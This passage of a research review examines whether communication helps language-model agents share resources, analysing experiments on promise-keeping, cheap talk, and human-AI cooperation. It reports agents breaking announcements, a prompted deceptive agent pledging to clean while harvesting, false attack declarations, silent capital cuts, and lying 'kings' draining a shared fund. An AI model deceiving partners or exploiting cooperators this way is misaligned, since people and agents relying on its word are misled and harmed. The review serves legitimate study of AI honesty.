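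Agents may dislike punishing members of their own group even when nobody's survival is at stake. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents wrote together with rules found by an automated search. The agents were reluctant to adopt punishments, while the search produced a rule telling them to punish anyone who contributed less than ten tokens. People seem more willing to adopt punishments, at least with practice, since most of the experienced Indiana groups chose fines.

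### One agent who can take what is left

Power can also work against an agreement. SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gives four agents a shared fund of $120. Whatever they leave in the fund doubles after each of 12 rounds, up to the original $120. An agent earns a third of a dollar for each dollar it takes, and each of the four agents earns a quarter of a dollar for each dollar left in the fund. An agent therefore earns slightly more in the current round by taking more, but the group earns the most if nobody takes anything.

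When the agents are equal, they choose at the same time and can each take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the fund and may lie about it.

Across eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie. The rate dropped with a boss even though a boss had no right to take more than anyone else.

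Selfishness alone does not explain why kings ruined the fund. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20 that round, and the fund grows back to $120. A king who takes all $75 earns $25, but then nobody earns anything again. A selfish king who planned ahead would wait until the last round to take everything, and GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that in the runs where the fund survived. GPT-5 groups lasted all 12 rounds with a boss but only 3.8 on average with a king. GPT-4o-mini groups with a king collapsed in the first round, even though the model chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test.

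The agents in SovSim could not talk, so it measures the effect of power but does not show whether discussion would have restrained a king. The closest evidence from people is discouraging, since talking did little to help the Indiana groups that faced unrestricted outsiders.

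## Measuring whether agents harvest what they said

Most simulations with talking agents report how long the resource lasted or how much the agents earned, but neither result shows whether the agents kept their agreements. A fish stock can survive several broken promises, and it can collapse even if everyone keeps to the agreed quota, because the quota was too high. To measure reliability, researchers have to compare what each agent said with what it then did. They do this in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same behaviour.

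### Scoring one fisher

Suppose three fishers share a lake that is full at the start of every round. Each may catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything that round. They agree on a cautious quota of two fish each. Two of them always keep to it. The third, Maria, announces her catch beforehand and sometimes says that she will exceed the quota.

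| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria announces | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maria catches | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Maria exceeded the quota in rounds 3, 5, 6 and 7, which is 50 percent of her choices. Her excess was two fish per breach on average, or one fish per round when averaged over all rounds. Reporting the average excess alongside the breach rate shows how large the breaches were as well as how common.

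Her record looks different when researchers compare her catches with her own announcements. She departed from them in three of eight rounds, taking less than she had announced in two and more in only one.

The gain available from breaking a promise is the most a player could earn if everyone else kept their word, minus what the player would earn by keeping the promise. The other two fishers take four fish between them, so Maria can always take five without destroying the lake. She can gain three fish by breaking her word after announcing two, and one fish after announcing four. Over the eight rounds she could have gained 16 fish. She gained three in round 3 and gave up a total of three in rounds 7 and 8, so she ended with the 24 fish she had announced.

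This measure shows whether an agent gave up anything by keeping its promise. If all three fishers had announced three fish, the available gain would have been zero, because a larger catch would have destroyed the lake.

Mutual information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the next action. It is the speaker-consistency measure from the tests on reinforcement learners, but expressed in bits. Suppose we record only whether Maria exceeded the quota. She did so in half the rounds, so an observer who didn't hear her announcements would have one bit of uncertainty. After announcing two fish, she kept to the quota three times in four, and after announcing four, she exceeded it three times in four. An observer who heard her announcements would therefore have 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so they carried 0.19 bits of information about whether she would exceed the quota.

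The score measures how much a speaker's messages help an observer predict her actions, not whether she is honest. If Maria always did the opposite of what she announced, her messages would carry a full bit. They would carry zero bits if she promised two fish every round, even if she always kept her word.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gives an example of uninformative promises in a setting other than a resource game. Agents running on three models stated how firmly they would comply with their instructions, then faced pressure to violate them. They made a strong commitment in every run and broke it in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model. Because the commitments were strong in every run, they did not help predict which runs would end in a violation.

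### Promises that the experimenters wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that language models departed from a public announcement in 56.6 percent of cases. But the experimenters had assigned these announcements rather than letting the models choose them.

The experiment used nine models and six games, each played once in groups of three to five. One of the games was Maria's lake, which collapses when the total catch exceeds three fish per fisher. A program generated every possible combination of announcements. For each combination, the program told a model what the model and the other players had announced, then asked what the model would do. The program did not simulate the other players beyond their announcements. The model was also instructed to maximize its payout.

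Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities. They expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants cared more about keeping their own promises than other people's.

A model could score high while ignoring the announcements. Three of the games have two options and three have six. If the assigned announcements are spread evenly over the options, a model that ignores them will match them by chance half the time in the first three games and one time in six in the others. It will therefore depart from them 66.7 percent of the time on average, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's score. 83 percent of GPT-5-mini's explanations for its departures did not mention the announcement, according to another model that rated them. At the other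 extreme, Qwen3-30B departed from its announcements only 29 percent of the time, so they seem to have influenced its choices.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the departures by who would gain if the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often the models chose each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

| Kind of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Chosen when available |
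|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Some of the assigned promises should not have been kept. In one example, the model has announced a catch of two fish and the other two fishers have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model takes one fish instead, it saves the lake and earns more, but it still counts as having broken its promise. Of the 56 possible sets of announcements by three fishers, 16 would destroy the lake if everyone kept their word.

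In the fishing game, the models departed from their announcements about 68 percent of the time, but this does not mean that they were ruining the fishery for their own benefit. An extra fish harms the others only if it destroys the lake, and then the agent that took it earns nothing either. Selfish departures should therefore be impossible, although the paper reports a few in groups of four.

The "sabotaging" label can also mislead, because Shi and colleagues measured only whether the lake survived. Maria's small catches in rounds 7 and 8 would count as sabotage, since she lost fish and the lake was safe anyway. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it would take two fish but took none, explaining that it did not trust its figure for the others' catch.

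The public-goods game gives clearer evidence of selfishness, because every profitable departure from an announced contribution costs the group money. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini contributed less than they had announced 83 percent of the time, while Qwen3-30B never did.

### Promises that the agents made themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own announcements in the same six games. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its action in private. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

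The table gives the results for the fishing game when all five agents ran on the same model. Each model played 20 runs.

| Model | Catches that differed from the announcement | First round | Last round | Differences already in the private plan | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2% | 86% | 71% | 54% | 1.12 fish |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.8% | 95% | 41% | 89% | 1.15 fish |
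| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% | 31% | 7% | 28% | 2.05 fish |

Five agents that each took three fish would have earned three each, and none could have gained by taking more. The GPT and Claude groups earned less than half of that. In the first round, the Claude agents earned nothing on average, so the lake must have collapsed in practically every run. An agent that announces a modest catch and takes a large one gains only if the others do not do the same. (The paper also lists a payoff of six fish in this game, which the rules do not allow, so the fishing data may contain an error.)

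Claude's private plans usually showed in advance that it would not do what it had announced. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

Agents can cooperate even when their actions don't match their announcements. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does best by ordering the expensive dish, but they are all better off if everyone orders the cheap one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one almost every time. They broke 98.4 percent of their announcements and earned 2.99 points a round, almost the 3.00 for mutual cooperation. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent but earned 2.00, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive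 dish.

Agents can become more honest without cooperating more. In the public-goods game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97 to 5 percent over ten rounds, but by the end its agents earned only 5.03 tokens a round. Agents earn 5.00 if nobody contributes and 7.50 if everyone contributes everything, so GPT-5.2's agents were apparently announcing that they would give almost nothing and then doing so. Claude's rate fell from 100 to 8 percent while its agents' earnings rose to 6.07, so they were cooperating more as well.

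Earnings were unequal in groups that mixed models. In a fishing group with four Llama agents, one Claude agent that announced first earned 3.58 fish a round, compared with about 2.08 for each of the others. The Llama agents did no worse than in all-Llama groups, so the Claude agent seems to have taken fish that they would have left in the lake. But in the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk.

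An agent whose actions don't match what it said may have confused cooperation with defection rather than intended to deceive anyone. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a two-player dilemma in which Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another exchange, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation.

### How a cheat can profit from talk

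In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages nearly doubled the earnings of one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones. All four agents used Gemma-3-12B. The deceptive agent's instructions described it as self-interested and said it might consider misleading the others.

In each round, each of the four agents chose whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters divided the apples, while cleaners earned nothing. Too much waste reduced the crop. Waste increased by eight units a round and each cleaner removed four, so two agents had to clean to keep it from building up.

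Messages helped the deceptive agent leave the cleaning to others. In silent games, its benevolent companions cleaned about 62 percent of the time, or 1.9 cleaners a round. With messages, they cleaned 71 to 78 percent of the time, or 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners a round, which was just enough to keep the waste down. The group's total earnings rose from 10.18 to 11.27 points, but each companion's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

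The benevolent agents could not clean without also helping the cheat, because everyone who harvests gains from a larger crop. They could stop helping the cheat only by letting the waste build up for themselves too. Fishers who share a lake face the same difficulty. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner that lies.

The deceptive agent pledged to clean in 43.1 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, compared with 0.3 percent for benevolent agents. After each agent chose to harvest or clean, the program reminded it of its choice and asked what it wanted to say. The other agents read the message before their next choice, along with a record of what everyone had done. These pledges therefore differed from ordinary broken promises, since they could misdescribe the choice the agent had just made or refer to the next round.

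Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured the mutual information between agents' messages and their next actions only in the prisoner's dilemma, controlling for the players' most recent actions. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits, and those from neutral agents 0.49. The deceptive agent's messages carried only 0.02 bits, because it usually promised to cooperate whatever it went on to do.

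The agent's private reasoning did not reveal the deception either. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified without error when the agent meant to defect despite promising to cooperate. But the researchers recorded this activity as the agent declared its choice, before it wrote the message, so the classifier may have detected only the decision to defect. That is less useful than detecting a plan to deceive.

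### False threats and silent cuts

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied declarations about attacks. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies, fought their neighbours and used up a shared biosphere. They could also declare whether they would attack next turn, and whom. The share of false declarations was 44 percent without permission to lie and 65 percent with it.

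Most of these agents threatened an attack they did not carry out, or attacked someone other than the target they had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations, which is the nearest equivalent to promising restraint and then overfishing. This is a share of all declarations, so if the agents seldom promised peace, they could have broken a large share of those promises. Some may also have changed their plans for good reasons, since a whole turn passed between the declaration and the attack.

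The declarations may still have protected the biosphere, which ran out in 7 percent of runs with declarations and 40 percent of runs without them. But fewer agents survived with declarations (35 percent, compared with 65 percent without) because other agents eliminated them.

An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which a manager reviewed two traders and divided capital between them. When the firm's founder attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares widened from 0.55 to 0.85 out of a total of 2.0. Yet the manager threatened to cut capital in only 0.3 percent of its messages, based on a search for listed phrases that could have missed other wordings. The wider gap also depended partly on one level of pressure.

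When one of the manager's reviews had both a clear tone and a change in capital, the two agreed 68 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of reviews had both. Someone who read only the reviews could have missed how unequally the manager treated the traders. Likewise, a fishery inspector who read the minutes of meetings but never weighed the catch could miss how unequal the harvests were.

The traders misreported their positions in only 4 of 1,200 decisions, even though a false report could have influenced how much capital they received. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, which had departed from 59 percent of its assigned announcements in the one-shot games. The first figure measures false reports of fact and the second measures departures from announced actions, so neither is a general rate of lying for that model.

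### Are agents less reliable than people?

The Indiana students invested more than they had agreed in 5 percent of choices with 10 tokens and 13 percent with 25, well below most of the rates for agents. But the students had discussed and agreed on a plan, and only investing too much counted as a breach. In both sets of experiments, Shi and colleagues counted any difference from an announcement, including a smaller catch, whether or not the group had agreed on anything.

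The payoffs differed as well. In the Indiana game, a player could always gain by exceeding the best quota while the others kept to it. In the fishing game, a player could gain by exceeding a more cautious announced catch, but not by exceeding an agreement to take three fish each. The agents also had instructions to maximize their payout, so an agent that broke a promise in order to earn more may simply have been following them. The students brought their own motives, including what Ostrom describes as a norm of keeping promises.

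People can also be unreliable when they have little chance to talk. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, most senders said on a written form that they would cooperate, yet most players defected. These brief announcements resemble the agents' messages more than the Indiana discussions do.

An average over several models may also be a poor basis for comparison. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies. Each model it tested either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all, so their average could resemble a human result without describing any of them.

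For a closer comparison, researchers could give agents the Indiana payoffs and let them discuss a quota before every round. They could count only investments above the quota as breaches, and report how large the breaches were and how much each agent stood to gain.

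## Do artificial agents lack what makes human talk work

Talk helps people mainly because they tend to keep promises and because a discussion gives everyone the same plan. Artificial agents might not get these benefits, for three reasons. They may lack an ability that people have, such as working out a quota. They may have the ability but no motive to use it, as when they lose nothing by breaking a promise. Or the experimental setting may not give them the chance, for example if they must fish before they can speak.

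| What helps people | Learners trained on reward alone | Language-model agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Only by trial and error | Often good, but does not guarantee restraint | Ability for learners, motive for models |
| A cost to breaking one's word | None unless researchers add one | Depends on the model and its instructions | Motive |
| Judging who is reliable | From actions, but with no shared language | From words and actions, though liars can profit | Ability |
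| Shared norms | None at the start | Present, but easy to change with a prompt | Motive |
| Group feeling | None | Some models respond to descriptions of friendly relations | Motive |
| Anger at cheats | None, though they can learn to use fines | Can punish firmly, sometimes too much | Ability to judge when punishment is worthwhile, and setting |

### Two views of a machine's promise

On one view, a language model only imitates promising. It has learned what people say when they agree to share, but it loses nothing by taking more fish than it agreed to. If this is right, it will break its promises whenever it gains by doing so.

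On the other view, the same training gives models norms that affect what they do. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that models learn concepts such as trust and fairness from human writing. Developers also train them to be helpful. If a model has learned that people who agree to a limit usually keep to it, talk could work for much the same reasons it does among people.

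Both views are compatible with artificial agents feeling no guilt. In the simple model of promise-keeping, all that matters is whether a player loses more than it gains by breaking a promise. A trained tendency to do as announced would protect a fishery as well as guilt would. To distinguish between the views, researchers need to observe what agents do when breaking a promise is profitable.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested agents with and without this temptation. In a stag hunt, groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but cooperated 96.7 percent of the time when each agent could send one word. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without communication and always when they could send messages. But an agent that expects the others to hunt stag does best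 by joining them, so both views predict that talk will help.

The same models played a ten-round public-goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed. Talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent, which is hard to explain if the agents' words had no effect on their choices. But average earnings fell from 184 tokens without talk to 128 with it.

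Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation cannot explain the lower average, because each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so punishment must have removed more tokens than the extra contributions added.

In another version, talk raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent. There, each contributed token returned a full token to the contributor, so giving cost nothing and there was no dilemma. (Reported earnings rose by only 5 percent in this version. The payoff rule implies a rise of about half, so one of these figures may be wrong.)

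### Content, extra text or the sender's name

Messages might affect agents simply by adding text to the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested this with four small models playing two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When each agent could send one sentence before every round, agents changed their action between rounds 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent without messages. Cooperation rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

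Part of this improvement came from correcting the agents' tendency to switch actions after every round. Without communication, 91.5 percent of the agents running on Qwen 2.5 did this, even in a game where cooperating was always best.

Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, changing only the latest message, and calculated how likely each model was to switch. The table shows the change in that likelihood, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean the model was less likely to switch.

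| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant text | −7.4 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +6.4 | +10.9 |

For Qwen, irrelevant text had more than half the effect of a real message. But when both texts appeared to come from the partner, the real one reduced expected switching by 21 points more, so the content mattered too. For Falcon, irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message. Granite barely responded to the latest message. Talk still made it much steadier over complete games, perhaps because the effects of earlier messages accumulated.

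The results therefore support parts of both views. They don't show whether agents kept promises, because an agent that promises to cooperate but always defects is also perfectly steady. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

### Understanding the problem

A reward-trained learner has to discover a sustainable harvest by trial and error. Many language models can calculate one but may not keep to it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public-goods games. Understanding the payoffs better can also make the advantage of cheating clearer.

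Yuan and colleagues found that silent copies of one model could usually sustain the GovSim fishery when a prompt guided their reasoning, since all five could follow the same rule. But thinking alike becomes a handicap when agents need to do different things. In another of the team's tests, two copies had to collect eight objects and got nothing in any step where both chose the same one. If both choose at random with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight on the first step. Their chance of collecting everything in four steps is at most

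7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27 percent.

The agents had up to ten steps. With the same guided reasoning and no randomness, they succeeded in only 0.7 percent of runs when the program gave them identical descriptions, but in every run when it gave them different parts in a shared plan just by labeling one the leader and the other the follower.

Copies also need to see the situation in the same way. In a version where both agents had to choose the same object, agents using ordinary reasoning succeeded 97 percent of the time, but they never succeeded when one of them saw the list of objects in reverse order. Agents using guided reasoning still succeeded 93 percent of the time with the list reversed.

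Eight copies playing the Indiana game could all invest 4 tokens without communicating. They would need labels or messages to reach the exact optimum, in which four invest 4 and four invest 5. They would also need messages if each knew something the others didn't, such as the condition of its part of the lake. Copies may therefore manage without talk when the resource is fully visible and equal shares are good enough. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether talk would have worked as well as their prompt.

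### A cost to breaking one's word

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, found that people's promises worked through an internalised norm, not through concern about what others expected. An artificial agent rewarded only for how much of the resource it takes has no such norm, so researchers would have to build one in.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes simulated agents with a simple form of guilt. Each agent had a counter that recorded its offences. When the count passed a threshold, the agent apologised and punished itself, both of which affected its payoff. Cooperation did not emerge if agents with guilt ignored their partners' attitudes to guilt, because agents without guilt easily outcompeted them. Giving guilt to one agent in a mixed group may therefore only make that agent easier to exploit.

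Whether language-model agents keep their promises depends heavily on their instructions. Wang and colleagues paired people with agents in a prisoner's dilemma and changed partners every round, so an agent could not lose a partner's future cooperation by cheating. Agents told to help their partner always kept their promises. "Fair" agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one but slightly favoured themselves, broke some, and selfish agents broke them often.

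The first result shows that agents can keep promises even when breaking them would increase their payout. But agents told to help their partner might have cooperated without promising anything. Instructions don't fully explain the behavior, though, since models told to maximize their own payout have differed widely in how often they broke assigned promises.

A version of Vanberg's partner-switching experiment would be a better test. If an agent treated its partner better after making a promise itself than after another agent had made that partner the same promise, then making the promise would have affected its behavior.

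### Judging who is reliable

A learning algorithm can adapt to a partner's actions but usually cannot explain its own strategy. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games. The best, S++, learned which of several ready-made strategies to use. It cooperated with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

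The researchers then gave the algorithm a fixed set of sentences and called the new version S#. Since each of its strategies had a clear purpose, S# could announce what it was trying to do. It could also choose a strategy that fitted its partner's proposal. In the final study, participants were not told whether their partners were human. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

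S# still sought a high payoff for itself, so this gap was in ability, not motive. Most learning algorithms have no such strategies to describe, only internal numbers that are hard to put into words. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to cooperate with people when it cannot talk, but does much better with similar machines.

Language models already have a language, and they have some ability to weigh what a partner says against what it does. Lorè and colleagues tested messages about mutual benefit and selfish messages that put the sender first. Gemma was more likely to change its action after the selfish message than after the mutual-benefit one if its partner had cooperated, and less likely if its partner had defected. A persistent liar can still profit from talk, as the deceptive agent in the clean-up game did.

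### Norms and group feeling

Models may learn norms from human writing, but a short text can displace those norms. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents play simpler games before the public-goods game with punishment, including short prisoner's dilemmas in which defection was the best choice. Another model summarised the lessons, and the agents read the summary before continuing. These agents earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 212 for agents that had not played the earlier games.

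Agents that played the same games but read bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251, so the experience itself had done no harm. The strategic lessons led agents to expect betrayal even in a longer game where cooperation could benefit them. People also learn to distrust others, but an agent's norms are less dependable if a page of bad advice can change them this much.

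Agents also respond to being told that they get on well. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a GovSim experiment in which prompts described how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other, or how open they were to each other's proposals. In groups of three, results were clearly better when all relations were positive than when all were negative in 10 of 12 comparisons.

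Describing relations as positive did not always work better than leaving them out. In groups of five, positive descriptions made little difference to GPT-4.1, greatly helped Llama-3.3-70B in some versions, and had mixed effects on the other two models. In groups of three, describing relations as neutral was worse than leaving them out in 11 of 12 comparisons. The agents seem to react more to the wording of the description than to group membership. They could talk in every version, so the experiment does not show whether friendly relations made discussion more effective.

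Friendly relations can also make agents agree too easily. In a separate test, three agents debated factual questions they had initially disagreed on. When the prompt made them very open to one another's opinions instead of resistant to them, unanimous answers rose from 34 to 77 percent, and unanimous wrong answers rose from 11 to 32 percent. A group of fishers that agrees this readily could settle on too high a quota.

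### Anger at cheats

Artificial agents can punish a cheat without feeling anger. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paired people with GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When players could not chat, the model almost always responded to a defection by defecting, for 2.4 rounds on average. People retaliated less often and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds.

Some agents punish too readily. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, a DeepSeek agent punished a player for giving 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15. It reasoned that paying one token to take three from that player was a good investment, but it didn't consider whether such a small difference was worth punishing. Indiana players could instead scold a cheat, which cost nothing and often restored the agreement.

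The setting can also hide what agents would do with more options. GovSim agents can complain about a cheat but cannot fine one, so their failure to stop a greedy newcomer does not show that they are unwilling to punish.

### People and AI agents in the same dilemma

People can benefit from talking to an agent even when they know it is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos recruited 234 people, most of whom played seven games with GPT-5.2, while the rest played with one another. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated with the model in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent with one chat before each game and 85 percent with a chat before every round. Those who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model that often, although the difference was only borderline statistically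 significant.

One chat may have been enough because the model was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, with or without chat. When cooperation broke down, the human player was usually the first to defect.

When players in these games offered to cooperate as long as their partner did, they followed through in 94 to 98 percent of the cases the researchers could check. They carried out threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine people and the model, so they do not show how often people alone kept their promises.

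The temptation to cheat was also weak. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. Defecting against a cooperator earned 37, a gain of 7 points, which was about half of the 13 gained from mutual cooperation. In theory, a 35 percent chance of another round would have been enough to sustain cooperation, so the chat only had to help players settle on a good equilibrium.

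People were less reliable when they met a new partner every round. Wang and colleagues recruited 1,152 people, who exchanged messages with another person or one of three kinds of AI agent before each choice. The researchers told only some participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but the key results were the same for those who weren't told. Participants who knew broke promises to all three kinds of agent more often than promises to people. They also cooperated less with the agents that always cooperated than with other people, so many seem to have taken advantage of those agents.

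Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as people did. Participants broke more promises to these agents than to people but also reached more agreements with them, which may explain why overall cooperation was similar.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't mean that dishonesty helps, because the three kinds of agent had different instructions and may have differed in many other ways that affected how people treated them. The strongest predictor of cooperation was how much people thought other participants were cooperating, which fits Bicchieri's account of social norms.

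When people talk with an AI, they too may lack some of the motive to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but felt less guilty about exploiting it.

How people treat a machine may depend on who loses when they cheat it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested 1,198 people and found that they reciprocated much more when another person would receive the machine's earnings. A fishing company's agent would earn money for its owner, so experiments in which nobody receives the machine's earnings may underestimate how well people would treat such an agent.

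Labels may also matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a ten-round public-goods game in which people played with a bot that the experimenters called either a human or an AI. Contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens to about 30–40 under both labels, and the label made a difference of only a few tokens. Players saw only anonymous information about the group as a whole, much as the Indiana students saw only the total investment.

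None of these experiments had people and AI agents negotiate over a stock that could run out. The closest, *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), gave AI assistants to 1,283 people playing in small groups. Each group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and the assistants gave advice but did not play. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but only for the first few rounds. Those that offered excuses for selfishness lowered contributions by more, and their effect lasted much longer.
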